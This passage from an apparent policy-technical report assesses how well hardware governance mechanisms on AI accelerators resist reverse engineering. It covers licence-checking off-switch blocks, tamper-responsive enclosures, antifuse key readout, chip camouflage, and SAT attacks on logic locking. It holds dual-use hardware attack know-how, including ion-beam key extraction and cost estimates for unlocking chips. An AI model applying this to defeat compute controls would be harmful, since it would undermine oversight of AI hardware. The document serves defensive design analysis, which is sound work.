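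*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012) reports a similar discovery using a different method. The researchers measured tiny changes in a chip's power consumption and extracted an undocumented key in 32 hours. They estimated that standard measurement equipment would have taken 2,000 years. The key opened factory test and debugging functions, but it wasn't enough on its own to read out the customer's design. Whether the maker intended it as a back door is disputed. Either way, a maker that leaves itself a secret way into a licensing circuit, for testing or emergencies, has to assume that someone will find it.

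The secure microcontroller that Thomas and Nedospasov analysed had gone undefeated for more than ten years, and the iPhone 7 had been on sale for about seven when Klix and colleagues published their study of its chip. Only weeks or months of these periods, or of the MIFARE card's 14 years, were spent on the work. The rest passed before somebody with the skills decided to try and was willing to publish. Others may have succeeded earlier and said nothing. A circuit that kept a state from using thousands of AI accelerators would attract attention on its first day.

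The iPhone chip also shows that a company with a clever circuit loses something valuable when the design gets out, even if the engineers did their job well. The chip's design exposed no security flaw, but a competitor who learned it would have gained Apple's know-how about simulating a button click, which Apple wanted to keep secret. The designer of a governance circuit has little such know-how to lose, because a licence check doesn't have to be original, only reliable.

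Makers of authentication chips have mostly learned the same lesson. *Practical reverse engineering of ECC-based authentication device with zero knowledge* (2020) outlines the history. Until the 1990s, many of these chips offered little more than a serial number or a private communication protocol. In the early 2000s, some used weak secret ciphers and others used standard ones. In the 2010s, makers concentrated on protecting the chip against physical attack.

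### What the delay is worth

Keeping a design secret still makes an attack more expensive. Karadağ and colleagues observe that hardware reverse engineering, unlike software reverse engineering, has no large community of hobbyists, because it needs expensive equipment and rare skills. Most people who might want to run an unlicensed chip can't take one apart. Anyone who can must still produce a clean netlist, at the cost estimated above, and with a published design they would have it for free.

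Knowing the layout can help an attacker even when the algorithm is a public standard. Hepp and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers wanted to extract the key from a chip running AES, the most widely used standard cipher, by disturbing the circuit with a laser. They first took apart a second copy of the chip to find its flip-flops, so they knew where to aim. Knowing these locations, together with some knowledge of how the chip carried out the cipher, cut the attack time by a factor of several hundred.

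The delay should be compared with how long the chip will be in use. Three months of analysis is 5% of a five-year service life. The two to six weeks estimated above for a state programme is about 1–2%, and a university group's nine months is 15%. The adversary also needs time to get a chip and, after the analysis, to find and exploit a flaw. These steps extend the period of safety, but much of the time they add would be needed even if the design were public.

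These percentages weight every month equally, which slightly understates the value of secrecy, because an AI chip is worth most when it is new. If its value halves every two years, the first three months account for about 10% of its five-year value. A regulator that only needs to hold a rival back for one generation of AI models might reasonably care about that.

Buying time for a replacement is a weaker argument for secrecy. CNAS estimated that hardening the security features on AI chips would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari, citing the same research, allows another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Three months is a small part of that, though it might be enough to finish a firmware update or a new chip that was nearly ready. The regulator would also have to know that reverse engineering had started, and a laboratory working quietly would give no warning.

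A maker also can't be confident about how long the delay will last. In 2013 researchers proposed hiding changes to a circuit in the doping, the treatment that gives each area of silicon its electrical properties, assuming that an analyst's microscope wouldn't show them. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could detect them. Protective coatings and sensors also do little to keep a design secret. Nohl and colleagues note that tamper-proofing can guard a key, but that someone can always photograph the structure of the circuit.

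But secrecy reduces independent review of the design. *Reviving Smart Card Analysis*, a talk from SRLabs, the Berlin security firm that Nohl founded, argued that secure chips shield their own software from independent analysis, and that makers and the laboratories they hire had repeatedly overlooked bugs. A maker can still show a secret design to selected reviewers under contract, as certification schemes for smart cards already require, but there are fewer of these reviewers, and all of them are chosen or paid by somebody with an interest in the result. CNAS wants the US government to run bug bounties and a public prize for finding flaws in AI chips' security features, which would be much less useful if entrants had to spend months recovering the circuit first.

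Starbug and Nohl (2008), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, add that companies often leave security out of the first design because they expect it to be expensive, then pay more to add it later. Secrecy makes it tempting to leave security out, because outsiders can't tell a weak circuit from a strong one until someone opens the chip.

### How specialists rate design information

Hepp and colleagues' scoring system, CRESS, gives a rough idea of how much specialists think design information matters. They built it on the 21 interviews described earlier, of which they could use 19 for most questions. Each person rated how strongly various factors should affect the severity of an attack. Five of these factors make up the exploitability score:

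| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Who the attacker is (entry point, EP) | 0.75 |
| What the attacker must first recover by reverse engineering (RR) | 0.73 |
| How difficult the attack is after that (AC) | 0.73 |
| How much access to the supply chain it needs (SI) | 0.69 |
| How much information about the design is available (AI) | 0.35 |

Information about the design has about half the weight of the others. Each factor also has a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the attack, and the score is a weighted geometric mean:

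exploitability = (EP^0.75 × RR^0.73 × AC^0.73 × SI^0.69 × AI^0.35)^(1/3.25)

The 3.25 is the sum of the weights. For available information, the two extreme values are 0.41 and 0.87, with 0.66 for a partly open design. If an open design gets the higher value, because it gives the attacker more to work with, opening a closed design multiplies the score by

(0.87 / 0.41)^(0.35/3.25) ≈ 1.084

That is a rise of about 8%. By comparison, the score falls by about 24% when the attack goes from one a hobbyist could carry out to one only a state could.

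There are several reasons not to rely on the 8%. The system later passes the score through a steep S-shaped curve, which Hepp and colleagues tuned so that changes in exploitability would show up in the final result. In the middle of the curve, raising the score from 0.61 to 0.66, also about 8%, raises the output from 0.37 to 0.62.

The direction of the effect is also less certain than its size. Hepp and colleagues publish exploitability scores for six example attacks, and these scores fit much better if the two values are swapped, with 0.87 for a closed design and 0.41 for an open one. The swap would make sense if the interviewees considered an attack more dangerous when it works without any published information.

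The biggest problem is that the system counts reverse engineering separately. To attack a closed licensing circuit, the adversary may have to work out what part of it does, which has a value of 0.11. An adversary who already has the design may only need to find the right cells on the die, which has a value of 0.50. That change alone raises the score by about 40%, far more than the 8% for the information itself. The interviews are decent evidence that specialists see little value in secrecy as a separate line of defence. They are weaker evidence of how much work secrecy makes for the attacker, and no evidence of how long that work takes.

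One of the six examples resembles the case of a governance circuit. An attacker reverse engineers a secret algorithm and finds that it relies on SHA-1, an old function for condensing messages that researchers had already publicly broken. Hepp and colleagues see little danger in this attack because someone could learn the same thing without reverse engineering, by studying the device's messages.

### Which adversaries secrecy stops

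How much this matters depends on who is trying to get around the rule. CNAS considers three settings: minimally adversarial, where owners have little reason to attack their chips; covertly adversarial, where they would cheat if they could avoid getting caught; and openly adversarial, where they don't care whether they are caught. CNAS uses "adversary" for companies trying to evade a regulation as well as for hostile states.

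Ansari sorts adversaries by their capabilities. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting will mostly look for weak firmware or mistakes in the licence-checking logic. Well-funded non-state groups in countries that tolerate them can also extract keys by measuring a chip's power use, or make a check fail by disturbing its power supply. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart completely and edit its circuits.

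Secrecy mainly works against adversaries with few resources. A cloud company that resents a reporting rule is unlikely to commission a teardown, and it could lose its business if it did. Against such a firm, a secret design may be enough until somebody else publishes a flaw. Commercial firms look for logical mistakes, and they don't need a laboratory to use one that has been published. In the MIFARE case, a few people did the difficult work, and within a couple of years anyone with a cheap card reader could download a program that recovered the keys.

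A well-funded group could pay a commercial laboratory to reverse engineer the chip and wait a month or two for the results. A state could easily afford this. Ansari argues that the more serious threat from states is a back door inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, which would affect a whole production run. A state able to insert one would probably already have the layout file.

For states, Ansari therefore recommends tamper evidence over tamper-proofing. Editing chips one at a time doesn't scale to thousands, so it should be enough if an attack leaves traces that an inspector can find later by examining the chips, cutting a few open, or noticing that some have vanished from the registry. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but has a good chance of detecting it. CNAS likewise suggests starting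 with tamper-evident chips where occasional inspections are possible, and working towards tamper-proof chips that would need fewer inspections.

This is a sensible standard for a treaty whose members have agreed to inspections. It is less useful for export controls, because nobody will inspect a smuggled accelerator in an undeclared data centre. It also doesn't cover an adversary who takes apart a few spare chips and finds a flaw they can exploit through the ordinary inputs of all the others. Only a registry that counts every chip, including broken ones, would show anything unusual.

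Tamper evidence deters adversaries who fear getting caught, and secrecy delays those who lack a laboratory. A state that has laboratories and no longer cares about detection is not deterred, and secrecy delays it only briefly. Protection against such a state depends on how well the circuit works once its design is known.

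## Designing the circuit so that disclosure does little harm

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the designer of a governance circuit assumes that the adversary has the complete netlist and the contents of the mask ROM. The harm from their disclosure depends on which keys the chip holds, where it stores them, and how hard the circuit is to alter on a working chip.

### Which keys the chip holds

An attestation circuit needs a private key because it has to prove to a distant verifier that a message comes from a genuine chip. An impostor who knows the whole design can simulate everything the chip does, so a genuine chip must hold a secret that isn't part of the design. A licensing circuit only has to check that a licence came from the regulator, so the private key can stay with the regulator.

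The designer has three main options:

| Key on the chip | What a full netlist gives an adversary | What extracting the key from one chip adds |
|---|---|---|
| One secret key shared by all chips | The key itself if it is in mask ROM, otherwise its location | Forged statements or licences for every chip |
| A separate secret key per chip | The key's location and how the circuit uses it | Forgeries for that chip only |
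| Only a public key, in mask ROM | A number that the maker could safely publish | Nothing |

The worst design gives every chip the same secret key. Some licensing schemes use a symmetric cipher, where the key that checks a licence can also make one. If all the chips share that key, anyone who extracts it can license all of them indefinitely. In attestation, an attacker with the shared key can sign as any chip of that model, and the verifier can't stop trusting the key without also rejecting every honest owner.

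If each chip has its own key, a stolen key compromises only that chip. A verifier can reject a key known to be stolen, and it may detect the theft itself if the same chip seems to answer from two places. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could load a stolen key onto another device, which would then answer location checks in the chip's place.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a licensing circuit that holds only a public key, stored in mask ROM. The circuit therefore contains no secret that an adversary could extract by imaging the chip or measuring its power use.

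The public key still has to be protected against change, because an adversary who substituted their own key could sign their own licences. Petrie prefers mask ROM to antifuses partly because nobody can misconfigure a key that the factory printed into the chip. The chip's serial number needs the same protection, because an owner who could change it could use a legal chip's licence on a smuggled one.

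This arrangement moves the risk to the regulator, whose signing key now controls every chip. Anyone who stole the key could license all the chips, and if the regulator lost every copy of it, they would all eventually stop working. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, requiring several independent parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The regulator can at least keep its key in a guarded building, which it can't do with a secret stored in chips the adversary owns.

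A key in mask ROM also can't be replaced after manufacture, and neither can a signature scheme built from fixed gates. If someone found a way to forge signatures, perhaps with a quantum computer, every deployed chip would be vulnerable. Petrie proposes using several signature schemes on the same chip, some of them designed to resist quantum computers.

### Where the chip keeps a secret

An attestation circuit needs a secret key, so its designer has to decide where to store it. Mask ROM is unsuitable because images of the chip reveal the ROM's contents. Video game enthusiasts already read the mask ROMs of old consoles this way, using free software that converts the images into data.

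Antifuses seemed much safer. Programming a modern antifuse breaks down a layer of insulation as little as a nanometre thick, and a scanning electron microscope can't show the damage. A transmission electron microscope can, but it works by sending electrons through a very thin slice of material, and someone has to cut each slice. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) quote one supplier as saying that the state of its memory was "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack. They estimate that reading a 256-bit key one bit at a time with a transmission microscope would cost more than half a million dollars.

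A team from the security firm IOActive found a much cheaper method. They targeted the RP2350, a 40 nm microcontroller that Raspberry Pi sells for about a dollar. Raspberry Pi had offered a prize for recovering a 128-bit secret from the chip's antifuses. The team used an established technique for finding manufacturing defects, in which an ion beam makes programmed and blank memory cells look different.

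An attacker would first need one to two weeks to develop the process on chips they had programmed themselves, according to IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025). After that, each target chip would take one or two days. A suitable machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but some universities rent one out for about $200 an hour, or roughly double that with an operator.

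The method's image shows only whether at least one antifuse in each pair is programmed. If one antifuse holds a key bit and the other is blank, as the researchers expect in many products, they can read the key exactly. If the designer stores the opposite of each key bit in the second antifuse, every pair looks the same and the basic method reveals nothing. Zonenberg and colleagues think an attacker could probably get around this defence too, but they haven't shown it.

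Raspberry Pi accepts the finding. Its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announces a revised chip that fixes several flaws found in the contest, but not this one. The company describes the readout as painstaking and expensive, and promises advice on storing secrets so that even a complete readout would do less harm.

IOActive tested only one supplier's memory at one node, but expects the technique to apply broadly. A designer of a governance circuit should probably assume that it does, since the chip will be in use for years and others will keep improving the method. Zonenberg and colleagues advise against assuming that any type of chip memory is safe from readout.

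### What the antifuse result means for per-chip keys

Sharing one key across all chips would be disastrous, because one or two days' work on a single chip would expose all the others. IOActive sees little additional risk if each chip has its own key, although an attacker can still read the key on any given chip.

The cost of extracting a key wouldn't be enough to protect expensive chips. A few hours of rented machine time and a day of preparation might cost one or two thousand dollars, while an accelerator costs $30,000. Time is a bigger obstacle, because at one or two days per chip, ten laboratories would need about three to five years to get through 10,000 chips.

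The method also destroys the chip, because the attacker has to remove most of its wiring. This is important for location checks. Suppose an owner wants to smuggle an accelerator out of Singapore and leave behind a device that answers in its place. The device needs the accelerator's private key, but the owner can't read that key without destroying the accelerator. They could take the key from a different chip, but the verifier would notice that the smuggled accelerator had stopped answering.

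The same applies to a symmetric licensing key that is unique to one chip. Extracting it would let the attacker license a chip that no longer works.

This protection disappears if the key is on a separate security chip, because the attacker can take that chip apart without destroying the accelerator. It also fails against methods that leave the chip working. In the same contest, another entrant obtained antifuse contents from the RP2350 by making the chip malfunction at the right moment. A designer who puts per-chip keys on the accelerator's own die should worry more about such attacks than about someone taking the chip apart and reading the keys under a microscope.

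One alternative is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a value from small manufacturing differences between chips. A common type uses ordinary memory cells. Each time the power comes on, a cell usually settles at the same value, 0 or 1, because of tiny differences between its transistors. The chip corrects for the few cells that change between power-ups and turns the pattern into a key. The netlist shows where the cells are but not their pattern, which differs on every chip.

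A PUF key isn't stored while the power is off, so an attacker has to measure the cells directly or capture the key while the chip is using it. O'Gara and colleagues note that this kind of PUF doesn't protect the rest of the chip from tampering. Ansari writes that using PUFs to identify AI chips needs more research on security and feasibility.

Some high-security devices keep their keys in battery-powered memory. The device erases the keys if a sensor detects tampering, and they are also lost if the battery fails. An antifuse can't be erased this way and keeps its contents without power. The disadvantage of battery-powered memory is that every accelerator needs a battery that works without interruption from the factory to the end of the accelerator's life.

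Zonenberg and colleagues also suggest encrypting the stored data with a circuit hidden among the chip's ordinary logic. This would slow an attacker who doesn't know the design. But if the encryption key is part of the layout, the protection ends when the attacker recovers the netlist.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

If a licensing circuit contains no secrets, an adversary's main options are to find a mistake in its logic or alter the chip. Petrie's design tries to make alteration impractical by putting thousands of small licence-checking blocks on each chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as directing data to one of two places.

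Every block works independently and needs its own signed licence for its own 128-bit nonce. A valid licence increases the block's usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Each operation that the block controls reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops these operations when the allowance reaches zero.

The chip stops by default because the regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip whose location it doesn't know, especially if the owner has disconnected the chip from the internet.

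The signature checker takes up most of each block. A published design for elliptic-curve signatures uses fewer than 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. A random number generator can take as few as 70 transistors. Petrie's limit of 40,000 transistors leaves a little room for the counter and the operation the block controls.

Knowing the design doesn't help anyone reuse an old licence. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day, and five years of use. That comes to about 3.65 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matches one of them is

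3.65 × 10¹² ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

This calculation depends on the generator producing unpredictable numbers. The MIFARE card's generator could produce only 65,535 different numbers. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, and including some blocks that use a counter instead. With a daily licence, the counter would need about 2,000 antifuse bits to last five years.

Another variant uses no cryptography. The regulator and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits. Petrie estimates that forging the next licence would then take about 2²⁵ guesses, or roughly a year at one guess per second. This variant would survive a breakthrough in codebreaking, but it puts secrets back on the chip. Petrie says any such secrets should differ from block to block,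 so that reading one block's secrets doesn't unlock the other blocks.

The design's protection comes from making an attacker defeat thousands of identical blocks separately, on every chip, without damaging the operations they control. The design does very little to hide the blocks. They would be easy to spot in a netlist, and an analyst would have to understand only one. Petrie mentions giving the blocks several different physical layouts, which would add some work.

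Repeating the same block doesn't protect against a design mistake, because every copy would contain it. An adversary with the netlist can search for such a mistake without time pressure. The designer's best protection is to have outsiders search for mistakes first, and to use blocks with different designs so that one mistake doesn't unlock the whole chip. Reviewers also need to check the complete layout, since a route through the chip that no block controls would let the owner avoid the licence check.

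### How many blocks a smaller chip can afford

Petrie's blocks are cheap on an advanced chip, but their cost depends on how many transistors the chip has:

share of the chip = number of blocks × 40,000 ÷ total transistors

Ten thousand blocks need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. A mature-node chip has far fewer transistors, so the same number of blocks takes up a much larger share of them.

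| Chip | Transistors | Share taken by 10,000 blocks | Blocks that fit in 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (5 nm-class) | 80 billion | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| NVIDIA GM200 (28 nm) | 8 billion | 5% | 1,000 |
| A smaller mature-node chip | 5 billion | 8% | 625 |
| A small chip for cameras or cars | 1 billion | 40% | 125 |

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that data centre owners might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demand it, and 20% with strong political support. An 8% increase in transistors would raise the total cost by less than 8%, because the silicon is only part of the price of an installed accelerator. That increase might therefore be acceptable under regulation, but a maker would be tempted to use fewer blocks.

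Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once the designer adds protection against attacks that measure the chip's power use or disturb its supply. If each block needed 80,000, then 10,000 blocks would take up 16% of the 5-billion-transistor chip, and 0.5% of the chip would hold only 312 blocks. This objection only partly applies to Petrie's main design. Its blocks contain no secrets that power measurements could reveal, so they don't need the large circuits that would hide them. They do need protection against disturbances that make a check pass when it should fail.

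The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Suppose each block must be altered separately and each alteration takes one hour on an ion-beam machine, though the hour is only a guess. With 625 blocks per chip, 10,000 chips would need 6.25 million hours, or about 240 machines running non-stop for three years. At $500,000 each, the machines would cost $120 million before staff and maintenance, so the project could afford them. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would need about 3,800 machines at a cost of $1.9 billion, which is more than its budget.

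Failures would add to the cost. If each alteration has a 99.9% chance of success and one failure ruins the chip, the attacker would save about 54% of chips with 625 blocks:

0.999⁶²⁵ ≈ 0.54

With 10,000 blocks, only about one chip in 20,000 would still work. At a 99% success rate, even 625 blocks would leave just 0.2% of the chips working.

Even so, the attack makes little economic sense if the AI chips themselves are made on a mature node. If each one matched Google's 2015 processor, all 10,000 would do about as much arithmetic as 465 H100s, which would cost about $14 million at $30,000 each. An adversary with hundreds of millions of dollars would do better to buy smuggled H100s. Physical alteration is a more serious concern when a mature-node security chip controls an advanced accelerator, because each successful alteration unlocks a much more valuable chip.

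### A single guarded processor

The main alternative to thousands of blocks is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing each accelerator inside a protective enclosure with a separate security processor, later called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this processor, which can record what the accelerator does, sign statements about it, or stop it from working. The processor can enforce many more rules than an off-switch can, and authorised parties can update those rules.

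Under the proposal, the whole design would be open source so that rival governments could check it for back doors. Its security therefore can't rely on secrecy, even for the first few months. Inspectors could image randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design.

Because the processor signs statements, it has to hold a private key. Petrie and colleagues would keep the key in battery-powered memory and surround the device with sensors, such as a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or moves it. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its keys. It could also disable the accelerator permanently, perhaps by blowing many microscopic fuses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes keeping the disabling mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely and destroy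 thousands of chips at once.

A simpler version of the enclosure only shows evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verifying what an accelerator has already done, provided that inspectors would notice tampering with a large number of devices. It isn't enough to enforce a promise about future use, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could open the enclosure and use the accelerator without restrictions. To enforce such a promise, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can get past the controls.

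Enclosures that respond to tampering already exist for small cryptographic devices. IBM sells one such device certified to the highest level of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for this equipment. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 2 cm layer of copper over a 700-watt chip would make the chip about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. A chip that used a tenth of the power over the same area would be only about 4°C hotter, so some mature-node chips would be much easier to enclose.

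False alarms are another problem. If 1% of enclosures wrongly detected tampering each year, the owner of 10,000 accelerators would lose 100 of them, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. If the enclosures only showed evidence of tampering, the owner would face 100 awkward inspections instead.

Ansari compares Petrie's blocks with a guarantee processor. The blocks have no protective boundary, but there are thousands of them spread across the chip. A guarantee processor is easier to protect because the designer can concentrate all the defences around it, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole mechanism. If several accelerators share an enclosure, one successful attack removes the restrictions on all of them. Petrie and colleagues say the public literature shows that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that it is unclear whether states can defeat them, or how much it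 would cost a state to defeat each further device.

A published design also lets an attacker practise on spare enclosures. O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to make that practice less useful: the device derives its key from small physical variations in the enclosure. Each enclosure then has its own key, and damaging the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can't recover the old key even if the tampering happened while it had no power. This is also a PUF, but unlike the memory-cell version, it protects everything inside the enclosure.

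The connection between the processor and the accelerator is another weak point. Someone who diverted accelerators before the factory fitted their guarantee processors would have unrestricted chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that an accelerator works only with its own processor. This requires adding a small governance circuit to the accelerator itself.

### Which defences survive at mature nodes

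Petrie lists the small size of modern transistors as one defence against physical alteration. On nodes below 7 nm, the features are too small for the most common ion-beam tools to edit precisely. Chips made on mature nodes lack this defence. At 28 nm, the finest wires are about three times as far apart as at 5 nm, and engineers regularly use ion beams on such chips to test design corrections. O'Gara and colleagues note that the equipment is also getting cheaper.

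Several of the other defences also depend on the node:

| Defence | At 28 nm and above |
|---|---|
| Keeping only a public key on the chip | As strong as on an advanced chip |
| Unpredictable nonces and signed licences | As strong |
| Detectors for disturbances to the power supply | As strong |
| A separate secret key for each chip | Still limits a theft to one chip, but researchers have read antifuses at 40 nm |
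| Features too small for common editing tools | Lost |
| Placing security transistors right beside essential ones | Weaker, because an attacker has more room to avoid damage |
| Thousands of independent blocks | Weaker, because the chip can afford fewer of them |
| Putting blocks inside a stack of memory chips | Usually unavailable, because few mature-node chips use such stacks |
| A tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure | As strong, and easier to cool around a low-power chip |

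Cryptographic defences still work on mature nodes because they don't depend on feature size. An adversary can't forge a licence, whether the circuit is 5 nm or 90 nm. Most of the defences that weaken protect the circuit from physical alteration. A designer can partly compensate by building redundancy into each block, such as several counters that must all agree, but this uses more transistors on a chip that has fewer to spare.

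For an accelerator made entirely at 28 nm, a few hundred blocks with no secret key would probably deter anyone who needs to profit from unlocking it. A state might still unlock it for other reasons, and if the chips were important enough to justify protecting against that, the designer could add an enclosure.

The choice is harder for a 4 nm accelerator that depends on a 40 nm guarantee processor. The accelerator's small features don't protect the processor, and a typical security chip is too small for thousands of blocks. An attacker can also extract the processor's key without damaging the accelerator. Almost all the physical protection therefore has to come from the enclosure and the pairing between the two chips.

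Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's die would solve part of this problem. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals are much harder to modify if they never leave the chip, and that nobody could divert the accelerator before the processor was fitted. But the accelerator's maker would have to cooperate, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace earlier ones in frontier AI development. A security circuit inside a proprietary 4 nm chip would also be harder for outsiders to check than a separate one on a mature node.

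## Techniques for hiding a circuit's function

A designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle can still try to slow down whoever takes the chip apart. Researchers have proposed four main techniques: cells that look alike but compute different functions, circuits that work only with a secret key loaded, chips made in two factories so that one never sees the whole design, and logic that exists only as data loaded after manufacture. Most of this research aims to stop factories from copying designs or making unauthorized extra chips to sell. A governance circuit mainly has to withstand an owner with finished chips and a laboratory, and some of the techniques work much worse against that adversary.

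### Camouflaged cells

An analyst normally works out what a cell does from its appearance, and camouflaging makes that unreliable. In one version, some of the contacts between the wiring and the transistors are dummies that carry no current. Which contacts are real determines whether the cell is a NAND, a NOR or an XOR gate, but all three look the same from above. Other versions vary the dopants, the impurities that set a transistor's behaviour without changing its shape. A designer can also disguise the wiring between cells.

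Shakya, Shen and colleagues (2019) proposed "covert gates", which look like ordinary library cells but have dummy inputs. A covert gate might look like a three-input NAND but ignore one input, because doping keeps the transistors behind that input permanently on or off. An analyst can pick out older camouflaged cells because they look unusual, but any cell on a chip with covert gates might be disguised.

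Camouflage slows only cell recognition. The analyst can still remove the layers, photograph them and trace the wires, but the resulting netlist contains some cells with several possible functions.

### How well-chosen inputs rule out combinations

Suppose a circuit has 20 camouflaged cells, each of which could be one of three gates. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. The analyst doesn't have to try them all, because each gate responds differently to certain inputs:

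| Inputs | NAND | NOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are enough to identify a cell. An analyst who could set every cell's inputs and read every output would need only two tests for all 20. In a real circuit the cells feed into each other, so one output may depend on several unknown cells. Even so, 32 tests would be enough if each one ruled out half of the remaining combinations.

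The difficulty is finding good tests. In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik published a method that uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. They aimed it at logic locking, but it also works on camouflage if key bits stand for each cell's possible functions. *Designing with Deception* (2025) describes the main steps:

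1. The solver looks for an input on which two possible versions of the circuit would give different outputs.
2. The analyst applies that input to a working chip and records the output.
3. The solver adds the result as a condition, which rules out every version that would have given a different output.
4. The process repeats until the solver proves that all the remaining versions behave identically.

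The solver doesn't have to list all 3.5 billion combinations, because a single condition can rule out a billion of them. *SAT-based Reverse Engineering of Gate-Level Schematics using Fault Injection and Probing* (2018) points out that the answer may not match the original gate for gate. It still computes the same function, which is enough for someone looking for a mistake in the logic.

The attack requires a working chip and some way to control the hidden circuit's inputs and see its outputs. Factory test modes often provide this access. Without a test mode, the solver has to model the circuit over many clock cycles, which makes the formula much larger.

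A licensing circuit is hard to test from outside because its signature check rejects almost every input. An analyst would learn very little about a disguised multiplier from thousands of rejections. The counter and the state machine are more worth hiding than a standard signature scheme, but their effects are easier to observe because the chip stops when its allowance runs out.

### What a microscope can still see

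An analyst may be able to identify the disguised cells without any tests. In 2014, Sugawara and colleagues examined a dedicated test chip whose cells got their functions from doping alone. They used passive voltage contrast, in which a beam of electrons or ions charges the exposed contacts, and the type of silicon underneath affects how much charge each contact keeps. Their slides show the contact layer, where some dots are clearly brighter than others.

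This experiment covered cells with a different type of dopant, but some camouflage instead changes the amount of dopant, which alters the voltage at which a transistor switches on. *Threshold-Dependent Camouflaged Cells to Secure Circuits Against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2016) proposes such cells and concedes that an analyst might identify them by how fast a chemical etches them, or by differences in power and delay. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) argues that voltage contrast should also expose dummy contacts, because they charge differently from real ones, but notes that nobody had yet demonstrated this.

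*Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes dopant-sensitive imaging as slow for chips with millions of transistors, and Dorschel and colleagues expect uniformly good images of a whole die to be costly. A small governance circuit is much easier to image. Petrie's licence-checking block would occupy less than 0.01 mm² at 28 nm, an area that takes about 22 minutes to image at the Bochum rate. Even if dopant-sensitive imaging took ten times as long, it would take under four hours.

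Covert gates may be harder to identify. *Scalable IP Mimicry* (2025) states that no published work had reverse engineered them. This is weak evidence, because Domenic Forte of the University of Florida worked on both that paper and the original covert gate proposal, and few outsiders have had a reason to try. Covert gates also depend on doping, so voltage contrast is the obvious method to try first.

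Camouflaged circuits have been built in silicon. *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging* (Fan, Koblah and Forte, 2026) cites a 65 nm adder from 2018 that ran at 3.6 GHz and received its function after manufacture. Fan and colleagues have taken their own work only as far as synthesis, with a 90 nm cell library. They used covert gates to disguise one cipher's substitution table as another's, and a graph neural network mostly identified the disguised table as the decoy. An attacker who believed the disguise would also misinterpret measurements of the chip's power use and fail to find the key.

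The disguised tables took 2–14% more area and up to 25% more power than the decoy circuit, which Fan and colleagues used as the baseline instead of the original circuit. A small cipher disguised as a large one has to be about as large as the decoy, so it could take up several times its original area. An attacker who suspected the trick could also repeat the power analysis for each of the common ciphers.

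### Logic locking

Logic locking adds gates that need a secret key. In the simplest version, the designer inserts an XOR gate into a wire and connects its second input to a key bit. If the bit is 0, the signal passes unchanged, and if it is 1, the gate inverts it. An XNOR gate does the reverse. Someone with the netlist but not the key can't tell which of these gates should invert their signals, and 128 key bits allow 2¹²⁸ combinations.

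The foundry manufactures the locked circuit without knowing the key, and a trusted party loads the key into protected memory afterwards. Unlike a licence, this key never expires and is normally the same on every copy of the chip.

*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between attackers who have a working chip and those who have only the locked netlist. The foundry has only the netlist while it makes the first batch, but it can buy a working chip once the chips go on sale. A chip owner has a working chip from the start and can use the solver attack.

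*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) tested this on four benchmark circuits, each locked with 128 key bits. The solver attack defeated simple XOR and XNOR locking in 19 seconds to 55 minutes. Locking that replaced gates with small lookup tables lasted 23 seconds to 84 minutes.

### Locking after 2015

The first response to the solver attack was to limit how many wrong keys each test could rule out. With Anti-SAT and SARLock, two schemes from 2016, each test eliminates only one, so the solver would need more tests than it could feasibly run. But a wrong key then gives wrong outputs for very few inputs, so a chip with the wrong key may still work well enough for a thief.

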